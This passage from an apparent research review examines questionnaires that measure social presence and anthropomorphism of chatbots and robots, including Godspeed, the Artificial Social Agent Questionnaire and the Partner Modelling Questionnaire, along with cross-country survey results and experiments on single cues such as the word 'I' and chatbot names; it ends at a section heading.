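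Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted earlier questionnaires for robots in *Development and validation of a robot social presence measurement dimension scale*. They selected 24 statements in six groups from a pool of 105 and showed them to three experts and five people who had used social robots. The experts thought people could not read a robot's feelings well enough to answer questions about them. The users said that they rarely paid attention to a robot's emotional expression and that the robots they met in daily life had fixed faces. Chen and colleagues removed the statements about understanding emotions but kept those about whether the robot's attitude affected the user's feelings.

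After two surveys, the questionnaire had 17 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. Five concern the robot's presence ("The social presence of robots is obvious to me"), four its behaviour, three its influence on the user's feelings, three mutual understanding and two attention. In the final survey of 494 people, average variance extracted ranged from 0.52 to 0.59 across the five groups and composite reliability from 0.71 to 0.85, all above the usual thresholds.

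A question can measure something different when it is about a machine. Chen and colleagues meant the statement "I do not think the social robot understands my expressions" to measure understanding, but the answers went together with those about distraction, and the statement was deleted. Respondents said in interviews that robots often reacted slowly or wrongly to several spoken commands in a row, so to these users failing to understand looked much like failing to listen.

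The robot scale doesn't fit chatbots well either. Almost everyone who uses a text chatbot would agree with "I am able to communicate with social robots through language" if it referred to the chatbot instead, so the answers would hardly distinguish one chatbot from another. Another statement, about sharing a space with the robot, makes little sense for a text chatbot. Two more are about whether the robot helped and whether the user could complete a job with it, so an agent may score higher for presence just because it is useful. Survey respondents also rated their past experience of social robots in general, rather than a single robot they had all just talked to.

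A questionnaire designed to rate people's personalities can be unreliable for rating chatbots. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 395 people rated the personalities of conversational agents. In the third, a standard questionnaire for human personality had poor reliability, and the answers didn't fall into groups that the researchers could interpret. Agreeableness and conscientiousness carried over partly from people to machines, but extraversion did not appear as a separate quality. Social presence questionnaires that were reliable for conversations between people may have similar problems, so researchers need to check their reliability again for chatbots.

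### One questionnaire for many kinds of agent

Fitrianie and colleagues developed the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire to assess machines, with help from more than 100 researchers. It covers 19 constructs, including trust, likeability and social presence. The long version has 90 statements. The short version has 24, one of which measures social presence. Answers run from −3 (disagree) through 0 (neither agree nor disagree) to 3 (agree), and researchers insert the name of their agent into each statement.

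Fitrianie and colleagues recommend using the long version of the questionnaire for the constructs a study is about and the short version for the rest, so that other researchers can compare agents. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a study that did this with a virtual child for helpline training. The researchers used the long version to measure human-like behaviour, natural behaviour, engagement and attitude, and added all 24 statements from the short version to measure the overall experience.

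The three statements about social presence are that the agent "has a social presence", that it "is a social entity" and that the user has "the same social presence" as the agent. Rating them is closer to giving an opinion about what the agent is than to reporting how the conversation felt. The passenger could decide that a chatbot counts as a social entity because it talks to people all day, even if she never felt that she was with someone. She may also be unsure what "social presence" means, since it is a researcher's term.

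The evidence for these three statements is mixed. Before the researchers settled the final wording, 20 experts judged which statements measured which construct. They nearly always recognised the social presence statements as measures of social presence. But when one of these statements appeared among those for another construct, experts accepted it as a measure of that construct 25% of the time, the highest rate in the questionnaire. In later surveys the three statements had a reliability of 0.67, which is low partly because there are so few of them. Five statements of the same quality would reach about 0.77. But three experts' predictions of how agents would rank on social presence correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings, compared with a median of 0.50 across the constructs they predicted.

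Each of the 1,066 raters watched a 30-second video of someone interacting with one of 29 agents. The agents included voice assistants, robots and film characters, plus a dog, a fish and a zombie for contrast. The questionnaire treats attentiveness as a separate construct, with statements such as "[The agent] is attentive".

| Agent | Attentiveness | Social presence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siri | 1.79 | −0.99 |
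| Alexa | 1.80 | −0.77 |
| HAL 9000, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 2.10 | −0.26 |
| Samantha, from *Her* | 2.16 | 0.10 |
| NAO, a small humanoid robot | 1.59 | 0.40 |
| A real fish | 1.98 | 0.54 |

Viewers found Siri and Alexa attentive but did not see them as social entities. The fish scored higher for social presence than every other agent except a cyborg from the *Terminator* films. Across all 29 agents, the two averages correlate at about 0.47, but the correlation falls to about 0.2 without a virtual therapist and a television with mood lighting, which scored low on both.

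The raters judged somebody else's conversation, and Fitrianie and colleagues warn that people who use an agent themselves may rate it differently. They collected the ratings in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was available, so the set contains no chatbot of the kind most people use now. The ratings are more useful for showing whether attentiveness and presence can differ than for estimating how a current chatbot would score.

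### Why researchers can't simply pool the scores

The passenger scored 2.2 on one measure and 6.0 on part of another because researchers disagree about what social presence includes. Köffer, Ortbach and Niehaves, who studied colleagues helping one another with computer problems, define it as "the feeling of human warmth". By this definition, a cold chatbot has little social presence even if it is attentive. Harms and Biocca count attention and understanding as parts of social presence, while Fitrianie and colleagues measure attentiveness separately from social presence.

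Answers to different questions about social presence can change by different amounts. In an experiment reported in *How to express social presence*, Sievers and Russwinkel (2026) had 32 people chat with two robots that ran on a language model. In the second conversation with one of them, the robot could also see and comment on the person's clothes and surroundings. After each conversation, people answered seven questions about social presence on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement that the robot "was really paying attention to me" rose from 3.13 to 3.84. Agreement that there was a personal connection hardly changed, going from 2.53 to 2.44.

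The average of all seven answers rose from 2.73 to 3.00, but one answer changed a lot and some of the others hardly changed. Only the change in attention remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 32 people, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in connection. Still, researchers would have concluded that vision increases social presence if they had asked only about attention, but not if they had asked only about connection.

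Reviewers often combine studies by averaging their Cohen's d values, which corrects for differences in the length of the questionnaires' scales but not in what they measure. Suppose the railway tests a better memory in two experiments, and finds a d of 0.6 for attention in one and 0 for warmth in the other. The average of 0.3 would describe neither result. A warmer style of writing might produce the opposite pattern and the same average, and a reviewer would then conclude that memory and warmth work equally well.

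Even studies that use the same questionnaire may not be comparable, because researchers often leave parts of it out:

- *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) measures social presence with only the co-presence and attention subscales of Networked Minds.
- In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, the researchers omitted behavioural interdependence because their participants had no joint task with the agent.
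- In *Towards an Engagement-Aware Attentive Artificial Listener for Multi-Party Interactions*, they replaced emotional interdependence with a direct question about attentive listening, since they had varied how attentive their robots seemed and not the robots' moods.

Each choice makes sense for its own study, but the passenger would score high on a version that kept attention and dropped the emotional subscales, and lower on the full questionnaire. Reviewers can avoid most of this problem by comparing warmth scores only with other warmth scores, and attention scores only with other attention scores. It would also help if more researchers gave the same users two questionnaires, to show how closely the scores agree.

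### One rating after the conversation

Whichever statements they choose, researchers usually collect the answers once, at the end. If the chatbot attends closely to the passenger for ten messages and then forgets the bicycle, there is no obvious way for her to rate whether it stayed focused on her "throughout". She might average a 7 and a 1 and mark a 4. Another passenger might mark a 4 because the chatbot was mildly attentive from start to finish. Their scores would be the same even though only the first passenger noticed a problem that a designer could fix.

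Respondents also choose their own standard of comparison. Someone who expected a menu of buttons may rate a chatbot 5 for sociability, while someone who talks to an AI companion every day may rate the same chatbot 3. Random assignment balances these differences, on average, between the groups in one experiment, but it can't make scores comparable between experiments run years apart, because people's expectations of chatbots change.

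The questions may also prompt some of the perceptions they are meant to measure. The passenger may not have thought about human warmth until she had to rate a statement about it. Her answer of 1 might mean that she had missed it, or only that she noticed its absence when asked.

Repeating the questionnaire solves part of the problem. Sievers and Russwinkel's participants answered the same questions after each of four conversations, so the researchers could see attention change. But by the second round, participants know what the researchers are interested in and may start to watch for it. That probably didn't cause the rise in attention, because the other robot, which remembered the first conversation but could not see, scored 3.09 both times.

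Researchers can also record behaviour during the exchange. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* tracked how far users turned their heads and whether they faced the direction of the agent's voice. For text chatbots, researchers can count compliments and personal disclosures in the transcript, as Shechtman and Horowitz did. These counts show when in the conversation people behaved socially, but someone who types "thanks" may do so out of habit, without feeling that anyone is there.

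## Questionnaires that measure anthropomorphism

A passenger who thanks a railway's chatbot may also have a view of what the chatbot is like, such as whether it is clever, kind or conscious. Researchers measure these views with a separate set of questionnaires, many of which come from research on robots. Respondents usually rate the agent on adjectives. The choice of adjectives matters because someone can find a chatbot's writing human-like and still deny that it has a mind.

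### The Godspeed word pairs

Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced one of the most popular questionnaires, now known as Godspeed, in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*. They thought engineers too often made up their own questions without testing them, which made results hard to compare. Each of the five qualities in the title has its own set of word pairs, and respondents mark a point from 1 to 5 between the two words in each pair. The table shows the five pairs for anthropomorphism, with invented ratings from a passenger who has used the cold but attentive railway chatbot.

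| Word pair | Passenger's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Fake – natural | 4 |
| Machinelike – humanlike | 2 |
| Unconscious – conscious | 2 |
| Artificial – lifelike | 2 |
| Moving rigidly – moving elegantly | no answer |

She can't answer the last question because a text chatbot doesn't move. Researchers who study text chatbots have to drop or replace this pair of words. In *Human-Delivered Conversation Versus AI Chatbot Conversation in Increasing Heart Attack Knowledge*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced it with "adaptive" and "rigid" for a chatbot that texts women about heart attack symptoms.

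The replacement can change the result. The passenger's four ratings average 2.5. If she also gave the chatbot a 5 for being adaptive, because it took her bicycle into account, her average would rise to 3.0. That half point is more than twice the largest difference an AI label made in Festor and colleagues' experiment, which also used five-point scales. Kim and colleagues also used seven points instead of five and put "natural" at 1 and "fake" at 7, so a high score in their study means the messages seemed mechanical.

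Borrowed questionnaires can also lose their structure when researchers use them for chatbots. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues tried several with 122 Americans before a study of AI chatbots. They discarded a published test of AI literacy because 47 of its 66 pairs of items hardly correlated. A trust questionnaire designed for "intelligent systems" produced three factors instead of its original four, and questions about fairness in organisations no longer divided into separate kinds of fairness. None of these questionnaires measured anthropomorphism. Some of the failures may also be due to chance, because 122 people is a small sample for a factor analysis.

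When Godspeed came out, nobody had fully validated it, even for robots. Bartneck and colleagues reported high reliability for the anthropomorphism pairs, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.86 and 0.93 in four sets of ratings. They also argued that the content was sound because the items came from studies carried out by experts. However, they ran no factor analysis to see whether the five pairs measure one quality, or whether they measure something different from the likeability pairs. They had too few participants to check whether people give the same answers twice. On the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* page, reviewers judge that the original paper meets four of 13 guidelines for developing a questionnaire. Bartneck and colleagues presented the questionnaires as a start and invited psychologists to validate them further.

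The word-pair format forces people to treat the two words as opposites, so that anything rated more human-like must also be rated less machine-like. Bartneck and colleagues offer weak support for the format by citing a study in which ratings of human-likeness and machine-likeness had a correlation of −0.23. True opposites would correlate at close to −1, whereas at −0.23 one rating accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The passenger might think that the chatbot writes as fluently as a person and answers as instantly as a machine, but on Godspeed she can only mark a 3, the same score that someone who had noticed neither would give.

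A rating of "humanlike" is also ambiguous. The passenger might be describing the chatbot's design or anthropomorphising it. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) concludes that current measures may not be able to separate the two.

### Rating single adjectives

Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng, in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*, tried to fix some of these problems with the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale. Respondents rate one adjective at a time, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("totally"), so they can call a robot both natural and creepy. Spatola and colleagues also avoided pairs because many of Godspeed's have an obviously good end and a bad end, such as "nice" and "awful", and people who like a robot may choose the good end every time without thinking about the particular words.

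They collected 44 words from Godspeed and from research on how people judge others, including work on dehumanisation (denying others human qualities). To remove repetition, they asked 118 English speakers to find synonyms in the list, then dropped one word from each pair that at least 80% considered synonyms. For "natural" and "lifelike", the figure was 93%. These words are the human ends of two of the five pairs of opposites in Godspeed's anthropomorphism scale, and this overlap probably explains some of that scale's high reliability.

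Next, 360 people each rated a picture of one robot on the 37 remaining words. The 20 robots ranged from a Roomba vacuum cleaner to Sophia, which has a human face. Spatola and colleagues then ran three more studies, finishing with a real robot. Factor analyses of the ratings gave the scale four parts:

- sociability, which concerns how warm and friendly the robot seems
- agency, which concerns whether it seems to think and have intentions
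- animacy, which concerns whether it seems alive
- disturbance, which concerns whether it is creepy or frightening

Disturbance is a useful addition because a robot can become more human-like and more unpleasant at the same time, and a single score for human-likeness would not show this. But the scale has no separate part for experience, the capacity to feel, which may be what researchers most want to measure for a companion chatbot that tells users it has missed them.

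The four parts may also not hold for chatbots. How the words group depends on how the things being rated differ, and the 20 robots differed widely, with a vacuum cleaner and Sophia among them. Text chatbots have no bodies and all of them converse, so they differ mainly in what they write. Ratings of "alive" might then vary with how warmly a chatbot writes, which would put the word in the same group as the words for sociability.

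### A questionnaire for machines that talk

Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) designed *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* for conversation from the start. It measures a user's beliefs about a machine's ability to communicate, which psychologists of language call a partner model. People adjust their speech to these beliefs, and may choose simpler words or pronounce them more carefully when they expect a machine to misunderstand. The questionnaire is for voice assistants without a body, but none of its 18 word pairs refers to a voice, so it should suit text chatbots with little change.

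| Part | Word pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Competence and dependability | competent – incompetent, dependable – unreliable, capable – incapable, consistent – inconsistent, reliable – uncertain, expert – amateur, efficient – inefficient, precise – vague, cooperative – uncooperative |
| Human-likeness | human-like – machine-like, life-like – tool-like, warm – cold, empathetic – apathetic, personal – generic, social – transactional |
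| Flexibility | flexible – inflexible, interpretive – literal, spontaneous – predetermined |

The railway's chatbot would score high on competence and low on human-likeness in the questionnaire, which also measures flexibility separately. This is a reason to doubt Kim and colleagues' replacement for the movement pair. "Adaptive" and "rigid" mean almost the same as "flexible" and "inflexible", which Doyle and colleagues found to belong to a different factor from human-likeness. The passenger's rating of 5 for "adaptive" may have raised her anthropomorphism score even though she didn't see the chatbot as any more human.

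Doyle and colleagues tested their questionnaire much more thoroughly than Bartneck and colleagues had tested Godspeed. They tried 51 word pairs on 390 people and kept 23. With a second sample of 117, they found that dropping five more pairs might make the structure more stable, and they confirmed this with a third sample of 254. Members of the third sample answered again 12 weeks later and again four weeks after that. Their scores were fairly stable, so the questionnaire measures more than a passing mood.

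Stability is less useful when researchers want to detect changes. In theory, people update their partner model during a conversation, for example when an assistant mishears them. Doyle and colleagues leave open how sensitive the questionnaire is to such events. If it mostly measures a fixed opinion of voice assistants, it will be a poor tool for comparing two versions of the same chatbot.

### Questions about minds

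Other researchers ask directly about mental qualities. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports an experiment in which people either chatted with the companion chatbot Replika every day or played word games. Participants rated statements such as "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Participants are less likely to mistake this statement for a question about writing style than they are the word "humanlike". However, the researchers averaged 22 items from four existing scales into a single anthropomorphism score, so someone who thinks Replika is self-aware could get the same score as someone who thinks only that it seems natural.

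Mind perception, the extent to which people see something as having a mind, is close enough to anthropomorphism that researchers sometimes measure both and compare them. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) did this for a robot, using Godspeed and a measure of mind perception. The robot's behavior and the researchers' description of it influenced how much mind people saw in the robot in virtual environments, but not in the real world. Answers about a machine's mind can therefore depend on what people hear beforehand, at least when the machine is only on a screen, as a chatbot is.

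The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) has very similar wording but measures how inclined a person is to anthropomorphise in general. Respondents rate how far various animals, machines and natural things, such as cows, cars and mountains, have minds, intentions, emotions, free will and consciousness. Their scores do not depend on which chatbot, if any, they have used. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) used the IDAQ to measure participants' general tendency to anthropomorphise and Godspeed to measure how they saw the language model in the experiment.

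There is little evidence that people with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphise find a given chatbot more human-like. As Doyle and colleagues predicted, their questionnaire did not correlate with the IDAQ. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, the general tendency had no significant effect on six ratings of an agent's personality taken together, although two of them, conscientiousness and humour, were slightly higher among people with a stronger tendency when considered individually. The version of the experiment that people took part in had a much larger effect, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.329, compared with 0.062 for the tendency.

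Most people in that sample had a low tendency to anthropomorphise, which makes any effect of the tendency harder to detect. The questionnaires also cover different qualities: the IDAQ is only about minds, while Doyle and colleagues' human-likeness pairs include warmth and being personal. A person can find a chatbot warm without believing that mountains have minds. The results mean that researchers can't use the IDAQ as a substitute for asking about the chatbot itself, but they don't refute the idea that some people see minds in machines more readily than others.

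### Appearance, capacity and personality

Each of these questionnaires covers a different part of human-likeness. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) uses the answers of 373 people to divide the human-likeness of text chatbots into appearance, capacity and personality, and measures each both directly and indirectly. Direct questions ask how human-like the chatbot is in some respect, while indirect questions ask whether it has a quality associated with people, such as warmth, without using the word "human-like".

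| Dimension | What the indirect questions measured |
| --- | --- |
| Appearance | a general impression; specific human-like features |
| Capacity | feeling and desiring; communicating; choosing; thinking |
| Personality | competence; warmth; morality |

The four capacities correspond roughly to the dimensions of mind perception: agency (choosing, thinking and communicating) and experience (feeling and desiring). Factor analysis separated them, which suggests that users of a text chatbot make this distinction. An average like the one in the Replika experiment would hide it.

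Measuring the dimensions separately is also useful in experiments on social cues. Ischen and colleagues used them to test cues common in customer service chatbots. A designer might expect a name and a picture to affect appearance, and an apology to affect warmth. An experimenter who measured only one overall score could miss either effect, or find an effect without knowing which dimension had changed.

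Ischen and colleagues conclude that direct and indirect questions should complement each other. Direct questions record what kind of thing the user takes the chatbot to be, while indirect questions record the qualities the user attributes to it, and the answers can differ. The passenger might say that the railway's chatbot is not human-like, because she knows it is software, yet agree that it can communicate and choose between trains. Researchers who asked only the direct question would conclude that she doesn't anthropomorphise the chatbot, while those who asked only the indirect questions might conclude that she does, even though the software arguably does choose between trains.

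### What 1,100 people thought of the same chatbot

Most developers of these questionnaires tested them in one or two languages. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries (200 in the United States and 100 in each of the others) about a chatbot they had just used. In the first of the paper's two experiments, participants chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday matters such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions.

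Participants then rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales, many of them from the research behind Godspeed and the IDAQ. About 68% chose one of the two points nearest "humanlike", and 25% one of the two nearest "machine-like". Even larger shares rated the chatbot as intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%). No more than 30% chose the non-human side of any scale. When asked what they would prefer in future, 76% wanted an AI more human-like than the one they had just talked to.

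The ratings differed considerably between countries. On the "humanlike" scale, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea averaged 3.29 (Cohen's d of about 0.57). The researchers grouped the countries after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap somewhat.

Culture is one possible explanation. Countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.52), but with only ten countries the correlation wasn't statistically significant. People in some countries also choose high numbers more readily than people in others, whatever the question. Online panels may add to the difference, because people who answer online surveys are probably less typical of the population in Nigeria than in Germany. To check whether people use the scales differently, researchers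 could have the same people rate something with no human qualities, such as a calculator, and see whether the gap between countries remains.

Ratings of human-likeness also varied with age, rising to a peak and then declining. The published coefficients put the peak at about 48, but they are rounded so heavily that it could be several years earlier or later. Men and women gave similar ratings, and so did heavy and light users of AI. The last result doesn't fit well with the idea that people stop responding socially to a technology once it is familiar, although heavy users may be people who liked chatbots in the first place.

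### Why people rated the chatbot as conscious but didn't mention it

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked people, in an open question, whether anything specific about the AI had made them feel they were, or were not, talking to a human. A language model sorted the answers using 38 labels. The most common topics were how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood the user's point of view and how fast it replied.

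| Topic | Share who mentioned it |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation flow | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | 24.4% |
| Response speed | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | under 0.5% |

Three-quarters of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than one in 200 brought up consciousness themselves. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the rating scales may have given people the idea. On this reading, someone who has just talked about recipes with the chatbot has no opinion on whether it is conscious. When a scale requires an answer, she marks a point towards "conscious" because the conversation was fluent.

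Alternatively, people may have thought the chatbot was conscious but had no reason to say so. The open question was about what had made the chatbot seem human. Nobody can observe consciousness directly, so people infer it from things like a sensible reply, and those are what they would name in their answers. In the same way, if someone asks how you could tell that your friend was happy, you mention her smile.

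The figures for intelligence support this second reading. Nine in ten participants rated the chatbot as intelligent, but fewer than one in ten mentioned intelligence. The idea of an intelligent chatbot had very probably occurred to them before the survey, so people evidently don't mention every quality they attribute to a chatbot.

About a tenth as many people mentioned intelligence as rated the chatbot intelligent. At the same ratio, about 7% would have mentioned consciousness, but fewer than a tenth that many did. This suggests that consciousness was further from people's minds than intelligence. However, fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, which is an ordinary thing to notice in a conversation, so a very low count may mean little.

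The labelling of the answers was also unreliable. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 participants' answers had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model matched their combined labels only moderately well. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but mislabelling can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 75% and 0.5%, because the model would have had to miss nearly every mention of consciousness.

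The order of the questions could help decide between the readings. The paper lists the rating scales before the open questions. If participants answered in that order, they had just seen the word "conscious" and still didn't use it in their open answers. That would make it less likely that they thought of consciousness as a reason the chatbot seemed human, but it wouldn't show that they had no belief about whether the chatbot was conscious.

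Perhaps many people also took "conscious" to mean something weaker than researchers do. A conscious person is awake and aware of what is going on around them, and a chatbot that keeps track of a conversation about dinner might seem to qualify. Translating the word into several languages makes different readings more likely. In the second experiment, a more human-like chatbot got higher ratings for "humanlike" but not for "conscious", so the "conscious" ratings at least didn't depend on the changes researchers made to the writing style.

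The 75% figure shows how people answer when asked to place a chatbot between two words after a pleasant conversation. It does not show that 75% of users believe chatbots are conscious in the sense that philosophers debate. To learn what people believed beforehand, researchers could ask a random half of participants, before any ratings, what they think goes on inside the chatbot when it replies. They could also offer "I've never thought about it" as an answer, and follow up by asking everyone what they meant by "conscious".

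### Whether the scales measure different things

Researchers often want to know whether people feel more accompanied by a chatbot that seems more human, or like it more. They can find out only if their questionnaires have discriminant validity, meaning that they measure different qualities. Suppose the railway asks its passengers two questions about anthropomorphism (how humanlike and how lifelike the chatbot is) and two about social presence (how much human warmth and how much sociability they sensed in it). The table shows invented correlations between the answers.

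| | Humanlike | Lifelike | Human warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifelike | 0.64 | | |
| Human warmth | 0.66 | 0.62 | |
| Sociability | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

If the two scales measured different qualities, answers should agree more within a scale than between scales. The two social presence answers do agree well, at 0.81. But answers for "humanlike" agree slightly more with those for "human warmth", a social presence item, than with those for "lifelike", the other item on the anthropomorphism scale.

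A statistic called HTMT (the heterotrait-monotrait ratio) turns this comparison into one number. The average correlation between the scales is (0.66 + 0.62 + 0.64 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.63. The correlations within the scales are 0.64 and 0.81, and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.72:

HTMT = 0.63 / √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.63 / 0.72 ≈ 0.88

Careless or uneven answers weaken every correlation in the table. The division corrects for this and estimates how strongly the two underlying qualities correlate. Some researchers accept any value below 0.90 as evidence that two scales differ, while stricter ones require a value below 0.85. The railway's scales would meet only the looser standard.

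A study of machine translation, *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), got almost the same result with real data. The HTMT between anthropomorphism and trust was 0.871. A model in which the two were perfectly correlated fitted the answers significantly worse, and the researchers concluded that anthropomorphism and trust are distinct but closely related. That conclusion looks weaker under another common check, which compares each scale's average variance extracted with the squared correlation between the scales. The square of 0.871 is 0.76, while the average variance extracted was 0.61 for anthropomorphism and just under 0.76 for trust. If the HTMT is close to the true correlation, as it should be, the anthropomorphism items share more variation with trust than they do, on average, with their own factor.

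Anthropomorphism was much easier to distinguish in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform. The study divided trust into three beliefs about the assistant: that it is able, that it has integrity and that it means well. Anthropomorphism correlated at 0.27 with each of the first two and at 0.48 with the third, all far below the limit. The task may explain the difference between the studies. A translation that reads as if a person wrote it is usually a good translation, so a reader who calls it human-like may already be praising it, whereas an assistant can seem human without being any more useful.

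The Godspeed questionnaires do worse. Spatola and colleagues cite research in which the scales for anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability and perceived intelligence correlated at between 0.69 and 0.89, and they conclude that all four measure the same thing. That conclusion is too strong for a correlation of 0.69, where about half of the variation in one scale is unexplained by the other. At 0.89, only about a fifth is unexplained. Some of the overlap arises because the pair "artificial – lifelike" appears in both the anthropomorphism and the animacy scales. The tendency to rate a likeable robot highly on everything probably accounts for more of it. If a friendlier chatbot gets a higher Godspeed score for anthropomorphism, an experimenter therefore can't be sure whether people saw more human qualities in it or just liked it more.

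Questionnaires for social presence and anthropomorphism sometimes share their words. Four of the six human-likeness pairs in Doyle and colleagues' questionnaire are nearly the same as the four that Short and colleagues used for the social presence of a medium:

| Social presence (Short and colleagues) | Human-likeness (Doyle and colleagues) |
| --- | --- |
| impersonal – personal | personal – generic |
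| insensitive – sensitive | empathetic – apathetic |
| cold – warm | warm – cold |
| unsociable – sociable | social – transactional |

If the same users answered both questionnaires, their scores would almost certainly correlate strongly because the questions are similar. Researchers could mistake this correlation for evidence that human-like chatbots create social presence.

The two perceptions may still be different. The fish in Fitrianie and colleagues' ratings scored high for social presence, though few people would call a fish human-like. Even a correlation of 0.9 can arise between two different things if one causes the other, just as warmer weather brings more people to the beach. Correlations among users of a single chatbot can't settle whether the perceptions are distinct. That takes an experiment in which something changes one score but not the other.

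In an experiment, the railway could improve the chatbot's memory for some passengers and add an apology and an emoticon for others. It would do best to avoid scales that share words. For example, it could measure social presence with the attention and co-presence statements from Networked Minds, and anthropomorphism with questions about whether the chatbot can think, choose and feel. If the better memory raised the attention scores but not the belief that the chatbot has feelings, the railway would have good evidence that passengers distinguish a chatbot that pays attention to them from one that has feelings.

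## Effects of single cues in wording and timing

The railway's chatty reply differs from the plain one in several cues, so passengers may find it more human even if one of those cues has no effect or puts them off. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of such cues by changing only one or a few at a time. Many of their experiments predate chatbots built on large language models and used scripted software.

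### Kinds of cue

Jasper Feine and colleagues grouped the social cues found in earlier research into four categories: verbal, visual, auditory and invisible. They divided these into ten subcategories and checked the grouping with a card-sorting exercise, according to *Human-Computer Studies* (2019), a notice from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Tsai and Chuan's *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?* (2024) divides verbal cues into content (what the agent writes) and style (how it writes it). A pause before a reply has no words, picture or sound, so it fits best among the invisible cues.

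*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers only text but classifies its cues in more detail. The team collected 395 replies from 50 sources, including news articles and social media posts in which someone had described a chatbot as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers marked everything in each reply that might make the system seem human, and the team sorted these cues into 19 types. The table shows some common cues with example replies from the collection.

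| Cue | What a chatbot wrote | Type of expression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I" | "I'm Pi" | self-awareness and identity |
| The chatbot's name | "Hello, this is Bing." | self-awareness and identity |
| The user's name | "So, how are you doing this morning, Dee?" | relationships |
| Greeting | "nice to meet you!" | agreeableness |
| Informal words | "Whatcha up to?" | deliberate choice of language |
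| Emoji | "YES! I'm excited for you!" and a red heart | emotions |
| Claim of feeling | "I can feel happy, sad, angry, surprised" | emotions |
| Claim of experience | "I used to be the same way" (about buying cheap incense) | reciprocation |
| Memory | "I will remember this conversation in a few months" | intelligence |

One sentence can belong to several types. Readers may take "Apologies for the mistake!" as conventional politeness or as sincere remorse. Even when a chatbot says it isn't human, as in "I'm just a language model!", it uses "I" and implies that it can compare itself with people. Hedges such as "maybe" and "not quite sure" are also on the list, though they may help readers see that an answer could be wrong.

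DeVrio and colleagues interpreted the replies generously and didn't ask any users what they perceived. Their list is a good source of cues to test, but it doesn't show which ones have much effect.

### "I" and names

The effect of "I" is easy to test because an experimenter can replace the word without changing the rest of the answer. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) did so in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, a study in which 2,165 American adults clicked through 20 ready-made questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, introduced with "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others. Some also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud. Participants then rated the system on five qualities adapted from the Godspeed questionnaire, for a total of up to 25 points.

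The word "I" had no significant effect on this total. The sample gave about an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d as small as 0.12, so any effect was probably tiny. The voice raised the total slightly (d of about 0.17).

This is strong evidence about "I" in an otherwise neutral answer, but weaker evidence about the pronoun in general, because the words after it may matter more. "I found" could describe what any search engine does, whereas "I was worried about you" attributes a feeling to the system. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and couldn't reply to the answers, so they had little reason to think about who "I" was.

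The effect of a name is harder to isolate because researchers often change names along with other cues. In a 2018 experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, Araujo gave one version of a chatbot a human name, informal language and conversational touches. People found it more human-like than a machine-like version, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, came from the name.

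In *Why should I use social chatbots?*, Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026) changed only the chatbot's name and picture. They used ChatGPT to write conversations between a user and a companion chatbot, and 180 people read five of them. The chatbots had either popular names and cartoon-like female avatars or neutral names and schematic avatars. On a seven-point scale, human-likeness averaged 3.62 with the human names and faces and 3.56 without them (d = 0.10), a difference that was not significant. Participants were slightly more willing to use the chatbots with human names and faces, but this difference was no longer significant after controlling for age and gender.

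Tsai and Chuan found a far larger effect when they tested their materials on 103 people in Taiwan. Participants rated screenshots of the start of a chat with a Red Bull chatbot. Human-likeness averaged 3.94 out of 7 when the chatbot had a human name and face, and 2.06 when it called itself Red Bull's chatbot and had a picture of the product (d of about 1.3).

The people in Taiwan had only an opening message to judge, so the name and face made up most of their evidence. Rüth and colleagues' participants had read whole conversations in fluent language, so a small avatar and a name added little. A drink is also less like a person than a schematic avatar is. A name probably affects the first impression of a chatbot and matters less as the conversation goes on, but confirming this would take an experiment that asks the same people at the start and again later in the conversation.

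### Informal words and emoji

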